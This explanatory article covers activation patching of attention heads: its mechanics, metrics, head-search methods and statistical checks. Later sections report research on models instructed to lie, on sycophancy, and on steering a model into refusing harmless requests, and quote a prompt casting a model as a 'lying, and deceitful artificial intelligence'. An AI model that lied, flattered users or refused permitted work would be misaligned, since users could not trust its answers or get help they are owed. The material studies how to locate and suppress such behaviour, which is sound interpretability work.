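# Patching attention heads to suppress a behaviour in language models, and what the results show

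## What is activation patching, and what does it mean to patch an attention head?

Activation patching is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. A researcher runs the network on one input, stores some of the numbers it computes along the way, and then writes them over the corresponding numbers while the network processes a second input. The effect of the patch is the resulting change in the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique.

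Patching attention heads can suppress a behaviour in a language model. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) instructed the chat model LLaMA-2-70b-chat to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions. They then replaced the outputs of 46 of its attention heads, 0.9% of the total, with outputs from a run in which they told the same model to be honest. The patched model answered correctly more than half the time for most combinations of prompt and subject matter that they tried.

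### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For example, "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

A layer does not replace the vector at a token's position. It computes something and adds the result. The running total at each position is the residual stream, and every part of the model reads from it and writes to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at layer l as

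h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h is the residual stream at one position, a is the contribution of the layer's attention and m that of its feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and only in one direction: a position can read from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones.

The attention in a layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. LLaMA-2-70b-chat has 64 heads in every layer. At each position a head computes a query, and for every position that it can read from it computes a key and a value, each time by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix of learned weights. A close match between query and key gives a position a large weight, and the head then adds up the values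 in proportion to their weights. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula:

head = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that sum to one. A head therefore does two separable jobs, selecting positions and copying information from them.

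The result at one position is the head output, usually written z. It is small: 128 numbers in LLaMA-2-70b-chat, against 8,192 in the residual stream. To get from one to the other, the layer joins the outputs of all its heads end to end and multiplies them by a large matrix, the output projection. The multiplication splits into blocks of rows, one block per head, so the attention contribution is a plain sum:

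a = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + zₙWₙ

This sum makes it possible to patch one head. Replacing z₁ with another value z₁′ changes the sum by (z₁′ − z₁)W₁ without changing the terms of the other heads in that layer. Here, "patching a head" means replacing its z before the output projection mixes the heads together. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, instead define their patch on the projected term z₁W₁, which gives the same result because W₁ is the same in every run.

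After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### A patch, step by step

A patch needs two prompts. The researcher copies activations from the donor run and pastes them into the recipient run. (Other authors write "source" and "destination", or "source" and "target".) The procedure goes as follows:

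1. Write two prompts that are alike except for the thing under study, such as an instruction to lie or a user's stated opinion.
2. Run the donor prompt and store the head outputs at the positions of interest.
3. Run the recipient prompt untouched and record its logits.
4. Run the recipient prompt again. Whenever the computation reaches a chosen head at a chosen position, overwrite its output with the stored one. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered residual stream.
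5. Compare the logits of the three runs.

Patching a head involves choosing which token positions to patch. Chen and colleagues patch only the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. Because attention never moves information to earlier positions, a patch there can affect the output only through later layers at that position. Campbell and colleagues patch the last 25 positions. On questions about scientific facts, the model instructed to lie gave 4.4% correct answers. Patching the 46 heads at all 25 positions raised this to 83.0%, while patching them at the last position alone raised it only to 8.8%.

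As an example of how to read the result, suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the options are (A) Sydney and (B) Canberra. The donor prompt contains only the question. The recipient prompt adds a sentence in which the user says they believe the answer is A. The logits below are invented.

| Run | Logit of B | Logit of A | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
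| Donor (no opinion) | 14.0 | 10.0 | +4.0 | 1 |
| Recipient (opinion for A) | 11.0 | 13.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Recipient, several heads patched | 12.5 | 11.0 | +1.5 | 0.58 |
| Recipient, one head patched | 11.5 | 12.5 | −1.0 | 0.17 |
| Recipient, model damaged | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.33 |

The logit difference is the score of one answer minus the score of the other:

LD = logit(B) − logit(A)

Recovery is the share of the gap between recipient and donor that the patch closes:

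Recovery = (LD of patched run − LD of recipient run) / (LD of donor run − LD of recipient run)

For the patch on several heads, recovery is (1.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.58. Zhang and Nanda (2023) normalise this way in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, and Chen and colleagues use the same formula, which they call normalised logit difference. Recovery usually lies between 0 and 1, but it falls below 0 if a patch pushes the model further from the donor's answer, and exceeds 1 if the patched logit difference is larger than the donor's.

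In the example, patching several heads flips the answer to Canberra, although it closes little more than half of the gap. Patching one head leaves the answer at Sydney, so accuracy would show no effect, while recovery would show a partial one. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to accuracy when searching for relevant components. They also prefer it to probability, because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference also ignores any component that raises both answers equally, such as one that raises the logits of all capitalised words.

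The last row of the table shows the weakness of the measure. The intervention has broken the computation, and the model no longer favours A or B. Recovery is still one third, because the recipient run began with a strong preference for the wrong answer and any damage weakens that preference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and advise checking the individual logits. In the example, the logit of B has fallen from 11 to 9, which would be unexpected if the patch had restored the right answer.

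Accuracy is still the natural measure of whether the model's answers are now right. Campbell and colleagues report accuracy throughout, so their 83.0% is the share of answers that were correct, not a measure of recovery.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Instead of using donor values, a researcher can replace a head's output with zero, which is the crudest choice. This method, zero ablation, shows how the model performs when the head contributes nothing. Kadem and Zheng credit Michel and colleagues with introducing it for attention heads in 2019. Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of the model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little. But zero is not a neutral value, because later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the results of zero ablation noisy in *Interpretability in the Wild*, perhaps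 for this reason.

They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. The average keeps only what the outputs have in common. If every prompt in the set calls for a person's name, the average still carries the information that a name comes next, but not which name. Mean ablation therefore shows how the model performs without the head's prompt-specific information, and what counts as prompt-specific depends on the reference set.

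Researchers choose which feature of a prompt to test by choosing the prompt that supplies the patched-in values. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A patch from a prompt about the Louvre finds the components that handle the landmark, while a patch from the Italian translation finds those that handle the language of the text. Patching a head whose output is the same in both runs has no effect, even if the model needs that head, because the patch replaces its output with an identical one. A patch therefore tests only whether the difference between the two prompts affects the answer through the patched heads. Because the patched-in values come from real runs on real text, patching also tends to keep the model closer to its normal operating range than ablation does.

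Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, h + αv, instead of replacing activations. The steering vector v is the same for every prompt, whereas a patch uses new values for each prompt and so needs a donor run each time. The strength α has no natural value, so the researcher has to find one that works. Steering shows whether a push in a given direction can produce or prevent the behaviour, but not which heads, if any, write that direction when the model runs without intervention. The terminology is not settled, and *PatchBench* (2026) uses "activation patching" for a set of steering methods.

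*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used three of these interventions on the same task. The small model Gemma 2-2B had to complete three-token patterns in which the last token repeats the first. Without examples, it followed the rule 1% of the time. Replacing the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads with outputs from a prompt that contained ten examples raised this to 56%. Adding a function vector (a vector built from head outputs, here representing the rule) at 25 times its original size raised it to 86%. When Wessel kept the vector in place but zero-ablated nine heads that retrieve the answer, the figure dropped to 13%, so the vector could supply the rule but not replace the heads that act on it.

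### Denoising and noising

Many papers call the run that shows the behaviour under study "clean" and the run that does not "corrupted". *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) formally defines two directions of patching. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted input and replaces a component's activation with the one from the clean run. Noising does the reverse, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether the patched activations suffice to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the original ones were necessary to maintain it. The two can rank heads differently, because a head's effect depends partly on the state of the rest of the model.

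When a patch suppresses a behaviour, whether it counts as denoising or noising depends on which run is called clean. For example, a patch might copy head outputs from an honest run into a lying run. Someone who regards honest answering as the normal behaviour calls the honest run clean and the patch denoising, because it restores honesty. Someone who wants to explain the lying calls the lying run clean and the patch noising, because it breaks the lie. Both are describing the same computation, so "the honest outputs suffice for honesty" and "the lying outputs were necessary for the lie" state the same finding here.

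Reversing the direction of a patch makes it a different experiment. Campbell and colleagues ran both directions. On the scientific facts, pasting honest outputs into the lying run raised accuracy from 4.4% to 83.0%, and pasting lying outputs into the honest run lowered it from 96.2% to 19.5%. The terms donor (the run that supplies the outputs) and recipient (the run that receives them) distinguish the two directions without labelling either behaviour as normal. In a suppression patch, the well-behaved run is the donor.

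### From mediation analysis to a circuit

The reasoning behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In an example from Judea Pearl, a drug acts on a disease directly but also gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also acts on the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, and the drug's effect through the aspirin is called the indirect effect.

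In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and a model's output. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, the team left "nurse" in the sentence and set the neuron to the value it takes when the sentence has "man", which is activation patching, though they didn't call it that. Researchers can run the same sentence through a model with and without any intervention, whereas a statistician can never observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

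To test heads, the team used sentences about two people, such as a nurse and a farmer, and swapped "she" for "he". Setting 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads to their values from the swapped sentence had as large an effect as setting all of them. The team intervened on the attention weights, which determine the positions a head reads from, rather than on the head output z, which is what the head passes on.

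Meng and colleagues called the technique causal tracing and used it to study where a model stores facts. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, then repeated the noisy run with one internal state restored to its original value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward layers accounted for most of the effect at that position, and attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

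Researchers now use random noise less often to make the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing but swapped the subject of the prompt for a different one instead of adding noise. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with the swapped subject. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend using pairs of natural prompts.

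Wang and colleagues applied the method to attention heads to try to explain a whole behaviour. Their task was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

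They traced the computation backwards from the logits with path patching, a variant in which the altered head output reaches only selected later components. The circuit they arrived at has 26 heads and carries out a simple procedure:

- Duplicate token heads detect, at the second "John", that this name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this on to the final position, where it turns attention away from "John".
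- Name mover heads, at the final position, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The three name movers are heads 9 and 6 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10, counting from zero. Their average attention weight on the right name is 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. In more than 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, against less than 20% for an average head. But when the team knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do little of this work in a normal run took over. The team called eight of these heads backup name movers.

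### What a successful patch establishes

Researchers draw conclusions of very different strength from a patch that works. The weakest is that the patch changes the behaviour on the prompts tested, which the experiment measures directly. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results don't cover inputs outside the set the prompts came from.

The claim that these particular heads matter for the behaviour is stronger and needs a comparison, because overwriting any group of heads disturbs a model to some degree. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a study of cues that sway a model's multiple-choice answers, found that random sets of eight heads recovered only 0.02 to 0.05 on average. By comparison, a recovery of 0.5 from eight chosen heads would be informative. A low score for a single head is less informative, because removing it can look harmless if other heads take over its role, as the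 backup name movers do.

The strongest claim is that the heads show how the model produces the behaviour. Supporting it requires an account of what the heads read, what they write and what later layers do with that output, which recovery alone doesn't provide. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's stored value fully recovers the right answer without revealing that the head is involved, because that value already includes the information the head copied.

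Besides patching, Wang and colleagues examined what each class of head attends to and tested the copying separately. They also predicted that if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of such sentences, against 0.7% of ordinary ones, and an extra mention of the subject alone did not increase errors. But a deliberate search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was incomplete even on a task much simpler than lying or flattery. A patch that stops a model from agreeing with a mistaken user could be replacing the user's opinion, the model's choice of answer, or something else that affects which of the two options the model favours,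 and the recovery score would be the same in each case.

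## How do researchers find a small set of heads, and how do they check that the set is special?

LLaMA-2-70b-chat has 5,120 heads, and the number of ways to choose 46 of them to patch has more than 110 digits, so researchers can't try every set. Instead, they score heads one at a time or build a set step by step. They then have to show that the chosen set does something that other sets of the same size don't.

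### Scoring heads singly

The most direct search is to patch each head in turn, measure the change in the output, and average over the prompt pairs. With N heads and P prompt pairs, this takes N × P patched runs, plus one donor run and one recipient run per pair. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 500 pairs, that is 72,000 patched runs, which is manageable for such a small model. Searching finer components takes far more runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in the model Chinchilla 70B for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each would need its own run.

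In a leave-one-out search, the researcher patches every head in a block of layers, confirms that the behaviour changes, and then repeats the patch with one head left out. The head's score is the amount of recovery lost without it. Campbell and colleagues found their 46 heads with a search of this kind. Its advantage is that it tests each head alongside the others that the final patch will include. But if two heads carry the same information, leaving out either one doesn't reduce the recovery, so both seem unnecessary.

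### Building a set

Greedy addition starts with the best single head, adds the next best, measures the whole set again, and keeps the added head only if the result improved. Damage to the model can also look like improvement, so some searches include a capability check, which tests whether the model still answers unrelated questions correctly.

*Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a search in detail. It looks for components to copy from a base model into a version that fine-tuning has taught to give bad medical advice:

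1. Rank 1,008 candidates (784 heads and 224 slices of the feed-forward networks) by how much fine-tuning changed their weights, and keep 200.
2. Patch each of the 200 alone, and keep those whose effect on medical questions lies at least three robust standard deviations above the median.
3. Score the survivors on science questions as well.
4. Add them one at a time, keeping each only if the medical score rises and the science score does not fall past a set limit.

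The search stopped at 17 heads. Which heads it selects depends on the order in which heads are added and on the limit in the last step. In a companion search for personality traits, that limit excluded the three candidates with the largest individual effects.

*Causal head gating* searches all heads at once. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, freeze the model's weights, and train only the gates. The loss they minimise is

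L(G) = −Σ log P(y | x; G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The first sum runs over the dataset and rewards gates that help the model predict the target text y after the prompt x. The second sum runs over the heads. In it, σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped to keep this term small. A positive λ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative λ towards 0. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with λ = 0, then continue from that fit twice, once with a positive λ and once with a negative λ. Heads that help with the task keep a high gate in both later fits, and heads that interfere with it keep a low one. The gates of irrelevant heads move towards 1 or 0 depending on the sign of λ.

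A fit trains only one number per head, so it takes minutes even on models with billions of parameters. But fits with different random seeds select different heads. Nam and colleagues used ten seeds for each of four Llama 3 models and three kinds of task, and 84% of heads counted as helpful or interfering in at least one seed. On syntax questions, 68.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B were helpful in at least one seed, but only 1.4% were helpful in all ten. The set from any single fit is evidently one of many that can support the same task.

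A contrastive version can suppress one ability while sparing another. Its objective is the loss on data the model should still handle minus the loss on data it should fail on. Nam and colleagues trained gates on five word tasks to stop the model from following written instructions but let it keep learning from examples, then tested them on a sixth task, turning singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy from instructions fell from 98% to 0%, while accuracy from examples fell only from 98% to 92%. Gates trained to do the reverse were less selective, cutting accuracy from examples to 0% but also accuracy from instructions to 21%.

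### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch without running any of them. Let M be the metric, such as the logit difference, and let z_R and z_D be a head's outputs in the recipient and donor runs. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

M(z_D) − M(z_R) ≈ (z_D − z_R) · ∂M/∂z

with the gradient ∂M/∂z taken in the recipient run. A single backward pass (the calculation that supplies gradients during training) produces this gradient for all heads together. The whole search therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many heads the model has.

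The estimate assumes that the rest of the network responds linearly, but softmax is nonlinear. Suppose a later head chooses between two positions, and its score for the first is higher by 6. Its attention weight on the first position is 0.998, where the softmax curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.0025. If a patch makes the second score higher by 6 instead, the linear estimate predicts that this weight will fall by 0.03, but it actually falls by 0.995. Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives of this kind, especially among queries and keys, which feed directly into a softmax. They found others where a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers, so a small error in either effect can reduce the estimate to almost zero.

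To fix the softmax problem, they recompute the attention weights exactly and only then apply the linear estimate. To address cancellation, they repeat the backward pass, blocking one layer's contribution at a time. They also recommend using attribution only to rank the candidates, then patching the top ones. This removes false positives, but a head with a mistakenly low score is never patched. To estimate how much a search has missed, they patch random groups of the remaining components.

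Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in five model families. On the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects, depending on model and task. One head in GPT-2 small, which helps detect repeated names, ranked 7th by real patching and 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Most of the error came from the response of the later network, and its leading term is

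½ δᵀHδ, where δ = z_D − z_R

and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. One extra backward pass is enough to compute it. Dividing its size by that of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score, which is available before any real patching. For the misranked head the score was 1.32, far above the suggested alarm level of 0.3, and the correction moved the head up to 12th. Adding the term reduced the error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. In the remaining one the difference between the runs was too large for the expansion, and the error rose from 22% to 47% until Zhang and Wang split the correction into smaller steps.

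| Search | What a high score means | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One head at a time | Patching this head alone changes the output | One patched run per head and prompt pair |
| Leave one out | The full patch works less well without this head | One patched run per head in the block and prompt pair |
| Greedy addition | This head improves the set built so far | One test of the set per candidate, after a first ranking |
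| Learned gates | The task suffers when this gate closes | A few short training runs |
| Attribution patching | A linear estimate says that patching this head matters | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair |

### Generative Causal Mediation

These searches usually score a head by its effect on a single answer token. But flattery or a writing style is spread across a whole response, so no single token represents it. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) extended the scoring to long responses and compared several ways of selecting heads.

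They wrote 50 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks. The two prompts in a pair differ at one token position, and the model's own responses to them, 128 tokens long, serve as the two texts to compare:

- **Refusal:** the original prompt is a harmless request, and the contrasting prompt is a harmful one. The aim is to make the model refuse the harmless request.
- **Sycophancy:** the user asks for a critique of a haiku, and says "I love this haiku" in the original and "I hate this haiku" in the contrasting prompt. The aim is a more critical response to the first.
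- **Verse:** the system prompt asks for prose in the original and for verse in the contrasting prompt. The aim is verse.

The contrasting prompt is the donor and the original prompt the recipient. With p_o for the original prompt, r_o and r_c for the original and contrasting responses, and z_c for the donor's head output, a head's indirect effect is

IE = log P(r_c | p_o, z ← z_c) − log P(r_o | p_o, z ← z_c)

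The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, so the formula extends the logit difference from one token to a whole text. It leaves out the same difference for the unpatched run, which is identical for every head and so doesn't affect the ranking. Like the logit difference, the value can rise when a patch merely damages the model, because damage makes the model's original response less likely.

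Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ranked heads by this effect in three ways: real patching, attribution patching, and knockouts (another name for zero ablation). They compared these rankings with random selection and with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on one head's activations to distinguish the two kinds of response. They then steered the chosen heads instead of patching in values from individual donor runs. For steering, they used either the difference between the average outputs on the two kinds of prompt, a scaled average of the donor outputs, or a learned edit called ReFT.

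The models were Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B. A fourth model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, judged the responses. A response counted as a success only if it received top marks for the intended change, relevance and fluency. The table gives success rates averaged over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads. The first three rows also average the published figures over models and steering methods.

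| Task | Patching | Attribution | Knockouts | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Verse | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| All | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Attribution matched real patching with a fraction of the computation, so its numerical errors mattered little here. Knockouts did no better than chance. A head that the model needs to write either response scores high in a knockout even if it carries no information about which one to choose.

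Patching's advantage over probes depends on the steering method. With the difference of averages, heads chosen by patching averaged 0.51, those chosen by probes 0.37 and random heads 0.32. With the scaled donor average, probes did better than patching on verse in two of the three models. These averages include many settings that nobody would use, such as strengths that ruin the text, so they measure how well a selection of heads works across good and bad settings, not how well it works at its best. At the best settings, steering 5% of the heads or fewer succeeded at least 80% of the time in every case except refusal on SOLAR.

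Choosing heads carefully was sometimes unnecessary. On the sycophancy task in Qwen, a random 3% of heads reached 100% at a suitable strength, and steering all heads at normal strength reached at least 94% on each of the three tasks. The sycophancy result is also narrower than the task's name suggests, since a model that criticises the haiku because the user hates it is still following the user's opinion. The chosen heads may therefore carry that opinion rather than the tendency to agree.

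Sankaranarayanan and colleagues measured all these figures on the same 50 prompts per task that they used to choose the heads. On other datasets, the best causal selections succeeded 10–30% of the time on sycophancy, 40–80% on refusal and 20–80% on verse. The new prompts were also of a different kind (creative writing prompts instead of short questions, for example), so the drop reflects both the change of material and a selection that fitted the first 50 prompts too closely.

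### Why the best heads look better than they are

A head's measured effect is its true effect plus noise from the choice of prompts. Ranking heads by measured effect favours those with large true effects and those whose scores the noise happened to raise, so the top heads' scores are too high on average. This bias grows with the number of heads compared.

In an extreme hypothetical case, 1,000 heads have no effect on average, but the recovery from patching any one of them varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging over 50 prompts reduces that standard deviation to 0.2/√50, or 0.028. The largest of 1,000 independent normal values lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best head will show a recovery of about 0.09, and the top ten will average about 0.075. If the effects of heads simply add up, patching those ten together gives a recovery of 0.75 on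 the same 50 prompts, but zero on average on new prompts.

Real heads differ in their true effects, which softens the problem. If the true effects are normally distributed around zero with variance τ² and the noise has variance s², the expected true effect of a head with measured effect x is

x · τ² / (τ² + s²)

When the noise is as large as the real differences between heads, half of a winner's score is luck. Using more prompts reduces s², but only a held-out test shows how much of the effect remains. Comparing the winners with random heads on the prompts used to select them is not enough, because selection inflates only the winners' scores. *High-Dimensional Statistics (2026)*, a review of open problems in the field, invites statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for this kind of screening.

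The bias in Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' results is probably smaller than in the example, because they chose heads by the probability of fixed texts and then judged newly generated ones. However, they used the same 50 prompts for both steps.

### Matched controls on GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran a fuller set of checks on a task simple enough to control. GPT-2 small read four common words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang generated 200 such prompts, used half to rank all 144 heads by their effect under zero ablation, and kept the other half for testing. A head's effect was the drop in the correct word's log-probability when Huang removed that head alone.

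On the held-out half, the top five heads had a mean effect of 0.412, so removing one of them divided the probability of the right word by about 1.5. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and 1,000 sets of five drawn from the same layers as the top five, which averaged 0.051. The second comparison matters because four of the top five were in the first two layers, where a disturbance can spread through the whole network. No set in either control reached 0.412, which gives p = 0.001, the smallest value that 1,000 draws can produce. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so luck in selecting the heads played little part on these uniform prompts.

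The five heads might still matter for everything the model does. To test this, Huang subtracted their effect on simple additions from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, against 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger run of 500 examples, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. A real difference should have become clearer with more examples. The chosen heads did pass this test in the smaller model DistilGPT2. For GPT-2 small, the evidence supports the claim that the five heads affect copying more than both controls do, but not that they are specific to copying.

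### What the code removes and what the metric registers

Huang had begun by auditing an existing program meant to zero single heads. To remove the first head in GPT-2 small, for example, the program zeroed the first 64 of the 768 numbers in the attention layer's output. It did this after the output projection, where every head contributes to all 768 numbers, so it deleted part of every head's contribution and left most of the intended head's contribution in place. Huang's corrected version zeroes the head before the projection.

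The two versions produced almost unrelated scores for the 144 heads (r = 0.057), and their top-five lists shared no heads. The faulty version also produced a ranking, so its output would not have raised suspicion. The same mistake is possible in patching, where a donor slice pasted in after the projection would mix parts of all the donor's heads.

The choice of metric can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of Huang's additions right and 99.5% of the copying prompts. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so no ablation could appear harmful on addition. On copying, ablating a head can make the model much less confident without changing its first choice. Log-probability still changed on both tasks.

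Probability also cannot fall below zero, so measuring it can miss heads that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda showed this on indirect object identification, where two heads in GPT-2 small work against the right name. After they swapped a name in the prompt, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so patching such a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which fell short of their threshold of two standard deviations from the mean of all heads. Measuring the logit difference instead identified both heads.

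The list of heads also depended on how the prompt was corrupted. Adding random noise to the repeated name detected one of the two duplicate token heads, while swapping the name detected neither. But with two of the three metrics, noise also made another head that helps with the task look harmful. After noise, the name mover heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, instead of favouring the right one, and restoring earlier heads didn't fully repair this.

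The heads Zhang and Nanda found also depended on which names they changed. When they changed the repeated mention of the name, they found at most one of the three name movers, but when they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, they found all three with nearly every combination of method and metric. They recommend trying several such changes.

### Does the same search find the same set twice?

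Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the result of a search varies. They studied edges, the connections between components, rather than whole heads, so their numbers don't carry over directly. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was typically half the mean effect. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 50 prompts would reduce these standard deviations to about 7% and 14% of the mean. That is enough to identify a component that stands out, but not to separate many components with similar scores near the cut-off.

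Méloux and colleagues tested how this affects whole circuits by drawing 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and repeating the search on each. They measured the overlap of two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap across models and tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable.

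Settings that papers often mention only in passing had larger effects. On a task that asks for a later year than the one in the prompt, two configurations of the search found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The circuits shared only three edges but reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 19% and 20%. So good performance alone doesn't show that a search has found the only set that works, or even the main one.

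Some of the variation comes from the scoring method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, weighted the gradients by how much each activation changes between the two inputs. When they resampled the data, the resulting circuits overlapped as much as those found without the weighting, or more. But they also found variation that better scoring cannot remove. They extracted a separate circuit from GPT-2 small for each sentence in a task that involves matching verbs to singular and plural nouns. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues had found a higher overlap, 0.799, when they paraphrased prompts, but they averaged over many prompts and did not paraphrase this task. If heads vary with the template as edges do, a held-out test that uses the same template does not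 show whether the chosen heads matter under another wording.

Few studies report all of these checks, and readers often can't find out which ones a result has passed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) cites two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that each was partly right and that their methods had made them incomparable. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticism at any time. The community would develop guidelines from this material, and a tracking system would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. Their sample guidelines call for null baselines, held-out data and, for activation patching, testing several sets of prompts and reporting how the outcome varies. They want such guidelines to set minimum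 requirements, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

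## Can patching a few dozen heads stop a model that was told to lie?

Patching a few dozen heads can stop a model that was told to lie from lying on simple true-or-false questions, for most subjects and most wordings of the instruction. Campbell and colleagues showed this with 46 heads in LLaMA-2-70b-chat, and later studies of smaller models found comparable effects with fewer heads. It is less clear whether the patched model has become honest, because it would score the same if the patch had only copied the right answer from another run.

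### Making a model lie reliably

A wrong answer is a lie only if the model could have given the right one. Campbell and colleagues therefore selected easy statements from a published set of true and false statements on six subjects. They kept a statement only if the much smaller LLaMA-2-7b-chat answered correctly with a probability above 0.85.

Each of their prompts has three parts: a system prompt that sets the model's role, a user prompt that asks whether a statement is true or false, and a prefix that begins the reply so that the next token should be "True" or "False". The honest system prompt is the standard one for Llama 2, which asks for helpful and honest answers. The main lying prompt describes the model as "an incorrect, lying, and deceitful artificial intelligence" that always gives the wrong answer.

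Without a prefix, the model seemed to answer "False" to nearly everything when told to lie. It gave "False" at once when the lie required it, but when the lie required "True", it tended to begin with filler such as "That's simple!", so comparing the two words at the first token favoured "False". With a prefix, the best lying prompts often brought accuracy below 5%, while honest prompts reached 95% or more. The same lying prompts worked poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the model.

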